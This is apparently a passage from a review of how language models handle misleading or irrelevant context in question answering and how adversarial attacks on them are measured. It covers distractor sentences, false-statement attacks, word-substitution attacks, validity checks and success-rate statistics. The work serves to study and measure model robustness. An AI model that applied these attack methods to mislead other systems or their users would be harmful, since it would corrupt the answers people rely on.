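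Training meant to make the model respect its context instead taught it to decide whether to answer mostly by the kind of question, not by whether the passage contained the answer. Showing the model each question with both contexts reduced over-answering to 18% on the multi-hop questions and 14% on SQuAD, with over-abstention at 11% and 8%.

An earlier paper, *Dancing in Chains* (2024), used similar training on Vicuna-7B, a chat model, with tasks that depend on a supplied text. The model became more faithful to the text, but its scores for following instructions fell by 37.9%, and shorter answers explained only part of the drop. Zhang and colleagues' models kept roughly their original scores on a standard test of instruction-following. The drop therefore seems avoidable, but the two studies used different models and training methods, and it's not clear which difference prevented it.

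### Trust and gullibility

All these methods assume that the passage is trustworthy. Longpre and colleagues reduced memorisation by adding passages to T5's training data in which they had replaced the original answer, so the model had to give the substitute to be marked correct. The memorisation ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training. Exact match also rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on unaltered questions whose answers had not appeared in training.

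But this training rewards a model for answering "Taiwan". Longpre and colleagues had observed that memory gave T5 some protection against obviously false passages, and they report the retrained model's results only for plausible substitutes.

PFaithBench gives some evidence of the effect on a newer model. Training Llama-3.1-8B with paired contexts raised its share of fictional answers from 29.6% to 47.0%, while its accuracy with the true passages hardly changed. The increase did not require fictional passages in training. Zhang and colleagues count it as an improvement because the model is prompted to go by the context, but it could be dangerous in a system that reads unchecked web pages. The effect was small in the two Qwen3 models, at 4 points or less.

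*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models trust true and false statements on the same questions. A question might ask for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015. The model can receive a true statement of that wage, a true statement of the wage a year later, or a false statement that gives the later wage as the wage for 2015. The last two statements suggest the same wrong answer. The 959 multiple-choice questions also let the model answer that it has insufficient information.

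They tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on questions each model had answered correctly without any context. A true statement about the wrong year, place or person led the models to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases. A false statement did so in 75.4%, so the models gave up a correct remembered answer much more often than they ignored a false statement.

Accepting the false statement may not always be a mistake, because the model has only its own memory to distinguish an error from a genuine update. Accepting the statement about the wrong year is harder to defend, because the date is stated. When Wang and colleagues asked directly whether such statements applied to the question, the models recognised only 62.4% as not applying. Even on questions where they recognised the mismatch, they chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time. These errors come from overlooking words in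 the question or the statement rather than from ignoring the context.

Adding the right statement cut the errors caused by the wrong year, place or person to 0.9%. False statements still misled the models in 21.0% of cases. The rate was 38.1% when the false statement came before the true one and 3.9% when it came after. If the models had used their memory to settle the contradiction, the order should not have mattered.

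Wang and colleagues also told the models to use only context that applied to the question and otherwise to abstain. This roughly halved the errors caused by true but inapplicable statements, but mainly because the models abstained far more often. They also gave fewer correct answers when the applicable statement was present, so the lower error rate alone does not show that the instruction succeeded.

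Small models can be even less able to answer from memory when a passage is misleading. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models gave 2,350 answers to questions paired with a misleading passage. They repeated the passage's false answer in 59.6% of cases, gave another wrong answer in 36.2%, and gave the right answer from memory in 4.3%. The last figure also depends on how many of the questions the models could answer correctly without the passage.

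Larger models are not reliably better at ignoring misleading context. *When Context Misleads* (2026) gave models false rules and misleading worked examples, and found that larger Qwen3 models were misled more often. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the factually correct answer only 13.56% of the time. Most of the effect in the Qwen3 models came from the worked examples, so those models may have been copying a demonstrated pattern more than relying on a passage's claims.

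Training can also make a model too distrustful of context. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that a model trained only against misleading cues may learn to discount all context. Its method adds matching examples with correct and irrelevant context, so the model cannot succeed by distrusting everything. Zhang and colleagues' paired contexts apply the same idea to whether the text is sufficient, rather than whether it is misleading.

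*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) tests a training method that emphasizes the model's memory. On questions the model could answer from memory, the method raised accuracy with wrong context by 22.89% on average over a similar method without that emphasis, while performance with correct context remained stable. Trusting memory is safest on these questions, but it would produce the wrong answer when the model's memory is out of date and the passage is right.

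## How should adversarial success be measured?

AddSent lowered the average F1 of sixteen models by 39 points. In a separate test, it caused QANet to give wrong answers to 508 of 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly. The first figure is a difference between two averages and the second is the share of correct answers lost, so the two are not interchangeable.

### Four measures from one test

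Suppose a test has N questions. The model answers B of them correctly before the attack, A after it, and R both times. The two most common measures are

accuracy under attack = A / N

attack success rate = (B − R) / B

Take a test of 1,000 questions in which the model gets 800 right before the attack and 420 after it, 400 of them right both times. The attack has turned 400 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. The same counts also give the drop in accuracy and the relative drop:

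| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 420 / 1,000 | 42% | How often the model is right during an attack |
| Drop in accuracy | 80% − 42% | 38 points | How much accuracy the attack costs across all questions |
| Relative drop | 38 / 80 | 47.5% | How much of the original accuracy the attack removes |
| Attack success rate | 400 / 800 | 50% | How often a right answer turns wrong |

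Accuracy under attack is the measure needed for choosing a system where attacks are common. In that setting, a model that falls from 90% to 45% is no worse than one that falls from 50% to 45%. Studying how fragile a model's right answers are requires the attack success rate, which excludes questions the model got wrong before the attack.

The relative drop resembles an attack success rate but is lower here, because the 20 questions that became right offset 20 of the losses. Some software avoids this difference by attacking only questions the model already gets right. The TextAttack library's guide *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* describes a run on 200 film reviews. The model classified 157 of them correctly, and the attack succeeded on 128 of those, a success rate of 81.5%. The model still classified the other 29 correctly, so its accuracy under attack was 29/200, or 14.5%. If the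 example above also left out questions the model first got wrong, its accuracy under attack would be 40% instead of 42%.

Measuring drops in points or as a percentage of the original score can change which model looks more robust. Under AddSent, the oldest and weakest of the sixteen models that Jia and Liang tested, a logistic regression, fell from 50.4 to 23.2 F1, while the BiDAF ensemble fell from 80.0 to 34.2. The ensemble lost far more points than the logistic regression (46 against 27), but their relative drops were similar (57% and 54%, respectively) because the logistic regression started from a lower score.

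F1 also complicates measurement because it gives partial credit, while an attack success rate requires each answer to be counted as right or wrong. If a model's answer changes from "John Elway" to "Elway", both F1 and exact match fall, even though the distractor has not led the model to a wrong answer.

The number of questions the attack could change also matters, because AddSent's average includes questions it left unchanged. If an attack could not change 100 of the 800 questions above, its 400 successes would be 50% of the right answers but 57% of the questions it changed.

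### Several attempts at one question

AddSent tries up to five sentences on each question and keeps the worst answer. Even a reader whom the sentences never mislead would score lower under this rule, because everyone makes occasional mistakes. If a reader errs with probability p on each attempt, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.05 and k = 5, this is 22.6%, so a reader who makes one mistake in twenty would appear to fail more than one question in five.

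Jia and Liang ran into this problem when they tested people. Three online workers copied an answer from each paragraph, and the majority answer counted, or a random one if all three differed. The workers scored 92.6 F1 on the original paragraphs, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent, which adds only one sentence. Jia and Liang attribute much of the 13-point loss under AddSent to ordinary mistakes, noting that if five groups of workers answered the same unchanged paragraph, at least one would probably get it wrong.

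If we treat 92.6 as the percentage of questions a panel gets right, five independent panels would all be right on only 68% of questions. This calculation is rough because F1 gives partial credit, but it shows that ordinary mistakes could account for more than the whole loss. The actual score was higher than 68, presumably because different panels tend to err on the same hard questions and some questions had fewer than five approved sentences.

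AddOneSent gives the fairer comparison between people and models, because AddSent keeps the worst of several answers, which makes people look more easily misled than they are. Under AddSent, the sixteen models lost 39.0 points on average, three times as many as people did. Under AddOneSent, the models lost 28.8 points, more than eight times the 3.4 points that people lost.

Extractive models such as BiDAF return the same answer whenever they receive the same text, so repeating an unchanged question would not lower their scores. Their additional drop in score under AddSent comes from the differences between the distractor sentences. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same prompt. A fair control for them is to ask the unchanged question as many times as the attack tries variations and keep the worst answer, as the attack does.

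Repeated attempts can also work in the model's favour, as in NoisyBench, where one right answer among several hides the failures.

### Checking that the attack is valid

Jia and Liang require that an adversarial example stay close to the original and that a person would still judge the expected answer correct. Otherwise, the model may be marked wrong for a correct answer.

The clearest evidence that rewording attacks can change a text's meaning comes from work on text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms. People rated whether the changes preserved a text's meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree". TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's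 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler had turned "riveting" into "baffling" and "romantic ride" into "sappy motorbike". If a classifier changes its verdict from positive to negative after such edits, it is not obviously mistaken.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter by adding a grammar checker and requiring closer similarity between the swapped words and between the whole texts. They used human ratings to set both similarity thresholds. On the three sets of reviews where people rated the results, the average rating rose to about 4, and the attack success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9%, from 93.2% to 5.3%, and from 86.6% to 10.6%.

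Checking every example by hand is expensive, so Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, tried using GPT-4 as the judge. They also studied text classifiers, and counted an attack as successful only if the altered text kept its meaning:

valid attack success rate = right answers turned wrong by a valid change / right answers before the attack

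They compared the results for five attacks that replace words:

| Attack | All successes | Valid successes, judged by people | Valid successes, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| Fast Alzantot | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% |

The ranking of the five attacks reverses completely when humans judge which successes are valid. The attack with the highest raw success rate has the lowest valid success rate, which suggests that some attacks succeed mainly by changing the meaning. BERTScore, a common automatic measure of similarity, would not have revealed this because it rated all five between 94.7% and 96.0%.

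BAE's result is poor because it uses a language model to find words that fit a gap, and those words can reverse the sentence's meaning. For example, both "like" and "hate" fit before "this movie". QA-Attack finds words the same way.

GPT-4 and people gave the same validity score, from 1 to 5, in 72% of cases, and were within one point of each other in 99%. Even a one-point difference can still greatly change the measured success rate. Zhou and colleagues trained a small language model on GPT-4's scores to make checking cheaper. On one set of film reviews, TextFooler succeeded against BERT 93.9% of the time without a validity check, 50.3% when this model had to score the altered text at least 2, and 16.0% when it had to score it at least 3.

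Strict rules can also make a model look more robust than it is, because they reject valid changes along with invalid ones. With each attack's usual rules, the valid success rate according to GPT-4 averaged 25.6% over four attacks on the film reviews. Requiring very high similarity between the sentences cut it to 3.5%. It rose to 37.8% when the small model guided the search instead, rejecting any change that scored below 3. An ordinary attack stops at the first change that fools the classifier, even an invalid one, without testing whether a valid change would have worked. So the low success rates that Morris and colleagues found with their similarity thresholds do not show that classifiers resist nearly all valid substitutions.

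Researchers must also decide what to do with the invalid attempts. Suppose 100 of the 400 successes in the earlier example are invalid. Dividing the remaining 300 by all 800 right answers gives 37.5%, but this counts the 100 invalid attempts as ones the model resisted. Leaving those questions out gives 300/700, or 43%. Neither calculation measures how the model would have done on valid versions of those 100 questions.

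In question answering, validity depends on the kind of change. A paraphrase is valid if it preserves the meaning. A distractor is supposed to say something new, so the people or models checking it should instead judge whether the original answer still follows from the passage and whether the new text supports another one.

### When two success rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. They discuss tests that try to make AI systems behave badly, but note that much of the argument applies to other kinds of evaluation. They treat an observed success rate as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds on cases drawn from a certain population.

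The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that fails this condition because it compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise but would not make the comparison fairer.

Comparing the success rate of a single attempt with the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds is an error. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts.

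The average failure rate on one attempt isn't enough to calculate the rate over several attempts. Two question-answering models could each fail 20% of the time on a single attempt, but the first always fails on the same fifth of the questions and never on the rest, while the second has a 20% chance of failing on every question. After five independent attempts per question, the first model still fails on only 20% of the questions, but the second has failed at least once on 67%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments. Over a wide range of settings, making a model's choice of words more random hardly changed the average attack success rate on one attempt, but it raised the rate over 49 attempts because more of the test cases gained a small chance of success.

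The second condition is measurement validity, meaning that each observed rate is a sound measurement of the probability it is supposed to estimate. The test cases have to represent the population the conclusion is about, and the grader has to recognise success reliably. A grader's errors bias the rate in a predictable way:

expected measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the grader counts as successes, and f is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time against each of two systems. For the first system, t is 0.76 and f is 0.16, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, t is 0.90 and f is 0.30, so the measured rate is 60%. The grader is right 80% of the time on both, but the second system appears much more vulnerable.

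In question answering, f is the share of right answers that the grader marks wrong after an attack. Exact match marks a right answer wrong whenever a model puts it in a full sentence, so it can make a language model look more vulnerable than an extractive model that makes the same number of real mistakes. Even if researchers use the same grader for every model, its error rate may differ between them, so they need to check a sample of its decisions for each model.

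Attacks also have to be compared under the same rules for what counts as an acceptable change. The TextFooler paper reported higher success rates than GeneticAttack's, but when Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same rules, GeneticAttack's did slightly better. With TextFooler's original rules, GeneticAttack's search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's 91.1%; with stricter rules, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from accepting looser synonyms. Its search does need far fewer queries, about 27 per text under the strict rules, compared with more than 4,000 for GeneticAttack's. The method of averaging can also mislead, as NoisyBench's harmonic mean did by enlarging the reported drops.

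### When gains and losses cancel

A model's accuracy can stay the same while many of its answers change. Suppose a model gets questions 1 to 7 of a ten-question test right and questions 8 to 10 wrong. After someone adds irrelevant text, it gets 6 and 7 wrong but 8 and 9 right. Accuracy is 70% both times, so the drop is zero, but four of the ten answers switched between right and wrong. The attack success rate is 29%, because two of the seven answers that were right became wrong.

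In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues measured such changes in eight language models using the made-up words described earlier. Adding these words moved GPT-5.5's average score by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks. The words were random strings of three to eight letters, screened to remove anything resembling common English. The study used up to 500 questions from each benchmark. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten texts. Another language model graded the answers. Models that could answer without written reasoning did so, and the others used their lowest reasoning setting.

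For each question i, the change Δᵢ is the share of right answers with the added text minus the share without it. Zhang and colleagues summarise the changes in two ways:

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

worst-tail degradation = the average fall in accuracy on the 10% of questions that got worse by the most

Taking absolute values prevents gains from cancelling losses. In the ten-question example, instability is 40%. The worst tenth is a single question that went from right to wrong, so worst-tail degradation is 100%.

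Both measures would be above zero even if the text had no effect. A model that gets a question right half the time might answer it correctly 8 times out of 20 in one round and 12 in the next. With 20 answers per round, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 13 points on such a question. Worst-tail degradation is inflated further because it picks out the questions with the largest falls, where chance has often made the fall look bigger.

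The same objection applies to the ordinary attack success rate. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, it will miss a tenth of the questions it got right in one round when asked them again, even without an attack.

To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues estimated a noise floor. They randomly drew "before" and "after" groups from the 20 answers each model had given without added text, and calculated both measures from them. Any change between these groups must be due to chance. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average from the observed values. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, observed instability was 9.5% and the noise floor was 4.6%, leaving 4.9%. For worst-tail degradation, subtracting the noise floor of 16.8% reduced the observed 28.9% to 12.2% after rounding, so chance accounted for more than half of the original figure.

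These are GPT-5.5's highest values on any of the four benchmarks. The table shows all eight models on GPQA, with the noise floor subtracted from the last two columns:

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change, points | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.3% | −0.9 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
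| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0% | −0.2 | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 54.5% | +0.6 | 6.6% | 22.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3% | 53.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4% | −2.1 | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6% | 21.5% |

Mistral Large 3 lost only three points on average, but it lost more than half its accuracy on the worst tenth of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has the highest instability mostly because it improved, by 8.5 points overall, when given thousands of meaningless words. We therefore can't tell from instability alone whether a change was harmful, and need the other two columns as well.

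The correction subtracted too much for gpt-oss-120b, leaving an instability of 1.2% even though the model's average change is 2.1 points. An average absolute change can never be smaller than the absolute value of the average change. GPQA also supplied only 190 questions, so each model's worst tenth consists of 19.

Zhang and colleagues also checked worst-tail degradation by using half of the answers to find the worst questions and the other half to measure how much accuracy fell on them, so that chance results in the first half could not inflate the measured drop. With this method, GPT-5.5's degradation on GPQA was 15.6% (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.4%). The method gave a higher value than the noise-floor method in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, so the main figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

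When the added text is meaningless, the affected questions differ from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the changes measured in two halves of one model's answers had an average correlation of 0.73, so most of each model's pattern is repeatable, but the average correlation between different models was 0.00. AddSent's sentences, which resemble an answer, tended to mislead several models at once. Researchers can therefore expect the questions one model fails to be harder for other models when the distractors resemble an answer, but not when the added text is meaningless.

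One of GPT-5.4's errors shows how small the difference can be. The question asked for 22 / 2 + 9 and gave ten options. Without the added text, the model first chose 19, then calculated 20 in its explanation and changed its answer. With the added text, it also chose 19 first, but then wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and kept that answer. Asking a model to work step by step before answering prevents many such errors. Doing so lowered GPT-4.1's instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3% and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7% to 6.4%.

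A more accurate model can be less stable. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, the version of Google's Gemma 4 12B trained to follow instructions scored 78.5%, compared with 58.5% for the version without that training. But the instruction-trained version also had higher worst-tail degradation, at 40.7% against 24.5%.

The made-up words had no meaning, but these models did not ignore them. The words changed some of the answers and raised instability above the noise floor. Text in the context can therefore affect an answer even when it conveys no information.

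### What to report

Accuracies before and after an attack are not enough to work out its success rate. In the example with 1,000 questions, a reader who knew only that accuracy fell from 80% to 42% could work out only that the model answered between 220 and 420 questions correctly both times, which puts the attack success rate between 47.5% and 72.5%. Researchers should therefore report the third count or release the result for each question. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that mismatched measures are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the original experiment kept such detailed records.

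Besides these counts, a report of adversarial success should state:

- how many attempts the attack made on each question, whether it chose them by consulting the model, and how many questions it left unchanged
- which changes the rules allowed, and in what share of a random sample people still gave the expected answer
- how people scored under the same rules, including the same number of attempts
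- how often answers changed when the model received the unchanged question again
- how the grader decided whether an answer was right, and how often it was mistaken for each model

An evaluation should also state what the wrong answers were. A success rate of 50% could describe a model that copied every wrong answer from the distractor or one that gave the same answers it would have given without any passage, and these two failures need different remedies.

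## How large a share of failures comes from ignoring context?

An attack success rate measures how many right answers turned wrong, but not where the wrong answers came from. To estimate how many came from ignoring the context, an experimenter has to trace each wrong answer to a source, which takes more than one run per question.

### Four runs of each question

The model should answer each question under four conditions:

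- with no passage, which gives the closed-book answer
- with the passage alone
- with the distractor alone
- with the passage and the distractor together

The wrong answers a model gives when it has both the passage and the distractor fall into four groups. Take the question about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and suppose a language model answers "Joe Montana" when it has no passage. If it gives that answer again with both texts, it has repeated its closed-book answer, as a model that ignored its context would. "Jeff Dean" comes from the distractor, and "John Elway, who led the Broncos to victory" overlaps the right answer. The fourth group holds all other wrong answers, including "Peyton Manning", which the model probably took from the wrong sentence of the passage.

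The run with the passage alone shows which failures the distractor caused. If the model answers "Peyton Manning" there too, it would have been wrong without the distractor. The run with the distractor alone shows whether the model answers a question about the Super Bowl from a sentence about the Champ Bowl. This second run reveals little about an extractive model, which usually has to copy something from whatever text it receives.

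Repeating a closed-book answer suggests that a model ignored the context but doesn't prove it, because the two answers can match by chance. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so a model that is wrong both with and without the passage always gives the same answer twice. With four options, two unrelated wrong guesses would match a third of the time. Chance matches are rarer on open questions. A model whose output is partly random may also give different closed-book answers on different runs, so the experimenter should collect a few and count a match with any of them.

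Sorting failures also misses cases where the model ignores the passage but still answers correctly because its closed-book answer is right. A model that has memorised many answers could therefore ignore its context often and still have few failures of this kind. Measuring how often it does so requires changing the answer in the passage, which is how the memorisation ratio is measured.

### An invented set of 100 failures

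Some wrong answers fit two classes. The numbers in this example are invented:

| What the wrong answer matches | Failures |
|---|---|
| Closed-book answer only | 12 |
| Closed-book answer and distractor | 10 |
| Distractor only | 50 |
| Distractor and part of the right answer | 6 |
| Part of the right answer only | 12 |
| None of these | 10 |

If each failure can go in only one class, the result depends on which match the experimenter checks first:

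| Class | Closed-book answer, then distractor, then overlap | Distractor, then closed-book answer, then overlap | Overlap, then closed-book answer, then distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the closed-book answer | 22 | 12 | 22 |
| Comes from the distractor | 56 | 66 | 50 |
| Overlaps the right answer | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Rest | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The share of failures that seems to come from ignoring context is 12% or 22% for the same model answers. Publishing the overlaps would let readers see this range.

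A further run can narrow the estimate. The experimenter can take the ten questions whose answers match both the model's memory and the distractor, put a different false answer in each distractor, and ask them again. If seven of the ten answers change to the new false answer, those seven came from the distractor, and the closed-book share is 15%.

This kind of overlap is likely with hard negatives, because a model with poor knowledge of the subject might give the same plausible wrong answer without using the passage. AddSent mostly avoids this by using fixed false answers, such as Jeff Dean for a question about a quarterback, that a model is unlikely to have learned in training.

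An answer can also span both the correct text and the distractor. BiDAF predicts the start and end of its answer independently, so the added sentence can change the predicted end without changing the start. Jia and Liang found that in 5.0% of the single model's failures and 1.6% of the ensemble's, the answer was more than 29 words long, longer than any correct answer in SQuAD's development set. Such an answer could start at the correct name and continue into the distractor.

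### Why two counts of distractor errors differ

Jia and Liang's finding that 96.6% of failures came from the added sentence seems to conflict with a more recent count. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh sorted 2,089 errors that the smaller ELECTRA model made on AddSent's examples:

| Error | Share of all errors |
|---|---|
| Wrong phrase | 37.8% |
| Partial match | 30.6% |
| Distant distractor | 15.4% |
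| Near distractor | 5.3% |
| Wrong year | 4.9% |
| Other | 5.9% |

The two distractor classes add up to 432 errors, or 20.7%.

Part of the gap comes from which errors each study counted. Jia and Liang included only questions that a model had answered exactly right before the attack, so that the failures would show the attack's effect. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh included every error, even those the model would have made without a distractor. If a model answers "Broncos" instead of "Denver Broncos" with or without the distractor, only Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh count the error.

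However, this cannot explain the whole gap. The smaller ELECTRA model scored 78.2% exact match on ordinary questions and 54.0% on AddSent. If the two sets of questions are otherwise equally hard, at least 24 of the 46 errors per 100 AddSent examples were on questions the model could answer without the distractor. If 96.6% of those 24 wrong answers came from the added sentence, distractors would account for at least half of all errors rather than a fifth.

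Some answers copied from a distractor may be in other classes, because each error is in only one class. For example, a false year copied from an added sentence could count as "wrong year" or "near distractor". Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh don't explain how they chose between classes, or what makes a distractor near or distant. A less likely explanation is that ELECTRA reacts to distractors differently from the older models, for example by choosing a wrong phrase elsewhere in the passage.

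The 2,089 errors are also too many for the reported accuracy of 54.0%. That count matches the breakdown by question complexity. The breakdown by question type covers fewer examples (3,194) and implies an accuracy of 53.7%. The two breakdowns may come from different versions of the model or different rules for marking answers. The paper's conclusion describes an analysis of 200 failures, not 2,089. The paper is a short preprint of a university course project, and the 20.7% is too uncertain to compare with Jia and Liang's figure.

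The preprint also attributes 40.4% of the errors to "negation confusion" and claims that the model systematically ignores words such as "not" and "never". This claim has little support. AddSent's rules replace names, numbers and adjectives but do not insert negations, and Jia and Liang had no category for negation when they sorted 100 failures by hand. In one of the preprint's examples of negation confusion, the added text is "some sources claim the Panthers were expected to win", which contains no negative word and doesn't resemble an AddSent sentence.

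The count also lacks a comparison with the examples that the model answered correctly. If negative words appeared in 40% of those too, finding them in 40% of the errors would not be evidence that they cause errors. The labels also overlap heavily, with 3,256 of them spread over 2,089 errors. Extra training on negation raised the larger ELECTRA's exact match by only 0.5 points, though other training had already removed most of its errors by then.

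BiDAF, Match-LSTM and ELECTRA all copy their answers from the passage, so neither count can include an answer recalled from memory that does not appear in the text. Whatever the true share of distractor errors, ignoring the passage in the strict sense explains essentially none of these models' failures. The share of failures caused by ignoring the passage is uncertain only for models that write their own answers or choose from a list.

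### What models achieve with part of the input

How many failures could come from ignoring the passage depends partly on the dataset, because some questions are much easier to answer without it than others. Kaushik and Lipton compared scores with the full input, with only the question and with only the passage:

| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, exact match | 70.7% | 0.6% | 10.9% |
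| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |

CNN and Who-did-What both use news articles and ask for a name missing from a sentence. CNN replaces all the names with codes, so a model cannot use what it has learned about a particular person. Who-did-What keeps the real names, and Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models memorise facts about them. Memorisation may explain part of the difference in question-only scores, but guessing is also easier in Who-did-What, which offers an average of 3.5 candidates per question, while an average CNN passage contains 26 names.

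These scores appear to come from models trained on the reduced input, so an ordinary model that ignores its passage may do worse. They are still useful for choosing a dataset. On the Children's Book Test, a model could ignore the passage and still get half the missing names right, so looking only at its failures would miss many cases where it ignored the passage. On SQuAD, an extractive model that ignored the passage would fail almost every time.

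The passage-only column concerns the opposite fault, ignoring the question. On Who-did-What, a model with no usable question came within 15 points of the score with both question and passage. To detect this fault, an experimenter should therefore add a run that pairs the passage with a random question. If the model gives the same answer to the random question as to the real one, the real question may have had little influence on the answer.

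Some datasets make these comparisons almost useless. bAbI is a set of 20 tasks with automatically generated stories and questions. On one task, a model scored 91% with only the question and 93% with both the story and the question, so its score hardly showed whether it had used the story. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, found that automated systems also beat random guessing on multiple-choice tests when they saw only part of the passage or none of it. They suggest that test writers use these scores to check how much a question depends on the text.

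### Four conditions on one language model

It is easier to tell whether an answer came from memory if we know what the model could have memorised. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) used nanochat, a family of small language models trained on a public collection of educational web pages. They searched those pages for answers to questions from Natural Questions and SQuAD, then used another language model to check whether the text around each match answered the question. They found support for 66.2% of the Natural Questions items and 70.9% of the SQuAD ones.

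The unsupported SQuAD questions give unusually clear evidence that a model is reading the passage. Without a passage, a version of nanochat with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered only 1.5% of them. With the original passage, it correctly answered 55.4%, and nearly all of those answers must have depended on the passage.

On supported questions, the same version reached 67.2% with the passage. Gu and colleagues take the difference as a sign that memory and the passage complement each other. The difference could also arise because supported questions concern familiar topics, which may be easier to read about even if the model has not memorised the answer.

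They then ran another nanochat model of the same size on supported questions under all four conditions. The passage this time was about 200 words from a web page the model had seen in training. The table gives the share of answers that a language model judged correct. In the rows with both texts, the passage comes first, furthest from the question, unless the row states otherwise:

| Context | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
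|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 22.6% |
| Distractor alone | 15.4% | 19.4% |
| Passage alone | 55.1% | 49.2% |
| Passage and one distractor | 47.8% | 44.7% |
| Passage and two distractors | 43.8% | 42.2% |
| Passage and four distractors | 36.7% | 37.8% |
| Passage and four distractors, passage next to the question | 45.7% | 43.2% |

Accuracy with only a distractor was below the closed-book score, so text that could not help the model still affected its answers. With four distractors, moving the passage next to the question raised accuracy by 9 points on SQuAD and 5 on Natural Questions. The order would have made no difference if the model always ignored its context.

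But the model might ignore a distant passage and read a near one, and the averages cannot rule this out. With four distractors and a distant passage, 63.3% of the SQuAD answers were wrong. Suppose the model ignored all the text on 76% of the questions and read perfectly on the other 24%. If its memory were equally good throughout, it would get 16.9% of the ignored questions right, and its overall accuracy would be

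0.24 × 100% + 0.76 × 16.9% ≈ 37%

This matches the observed score, and every failure would come from ignoring context. But a model that never ignored its context and copied all its wrong answers from distractors could have the same score, so the four averages are compatible with any share from none to all. To measure the share, an experimenter needs the model's answers to each question under each condition to see which ones match.

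### Failures without any distracting text

Some failures in long contexts may have causes other than ignoring the passage or being distracted by other text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the information needed for a task at the start of the context and the question at the end, with up to about 30,000 tokens of filler between them. The tasks were adding three of 50 listed numbers, solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and writing short programs (HumanEval).

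With essays added as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still copy out the information and the question word for word for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, but its accuracy on these problems fell by 24.2%. The copying and the solving used separate prompts, so the result shows that the model could find the text when asked to, not that it used the text when solving the problem.

Du and colleagues then tried filler with as little content as possible. They replaced the essays with blank spaces, and later masked the filler, which means they prevented the model from attending to any of it. With masking, the only text that could influence the answer was the same information and question as in the short version. The remaining difference was position, because the model still processed the question as if it came thousands of tokens after the information. The table shows accuracy with no filler and with 30,000 masked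 tokens:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0 → 47.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 → 66.5 | 64.5 → 49.4 |
| MMLU | 62.8 → 41.7 | 53.8 → 42.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 → 7.3 | 34.8 → 26.9 |

Distraction cannot explain these losses, since the model had no access to the distracting text. Ignoring the information altogether is not a good explanation either, because Llama could not have added three of the listed numbers correctly 47% of the time without using the list. It may still have given the list too little weight on the questions it got wrong, but the test doesn't measure this.

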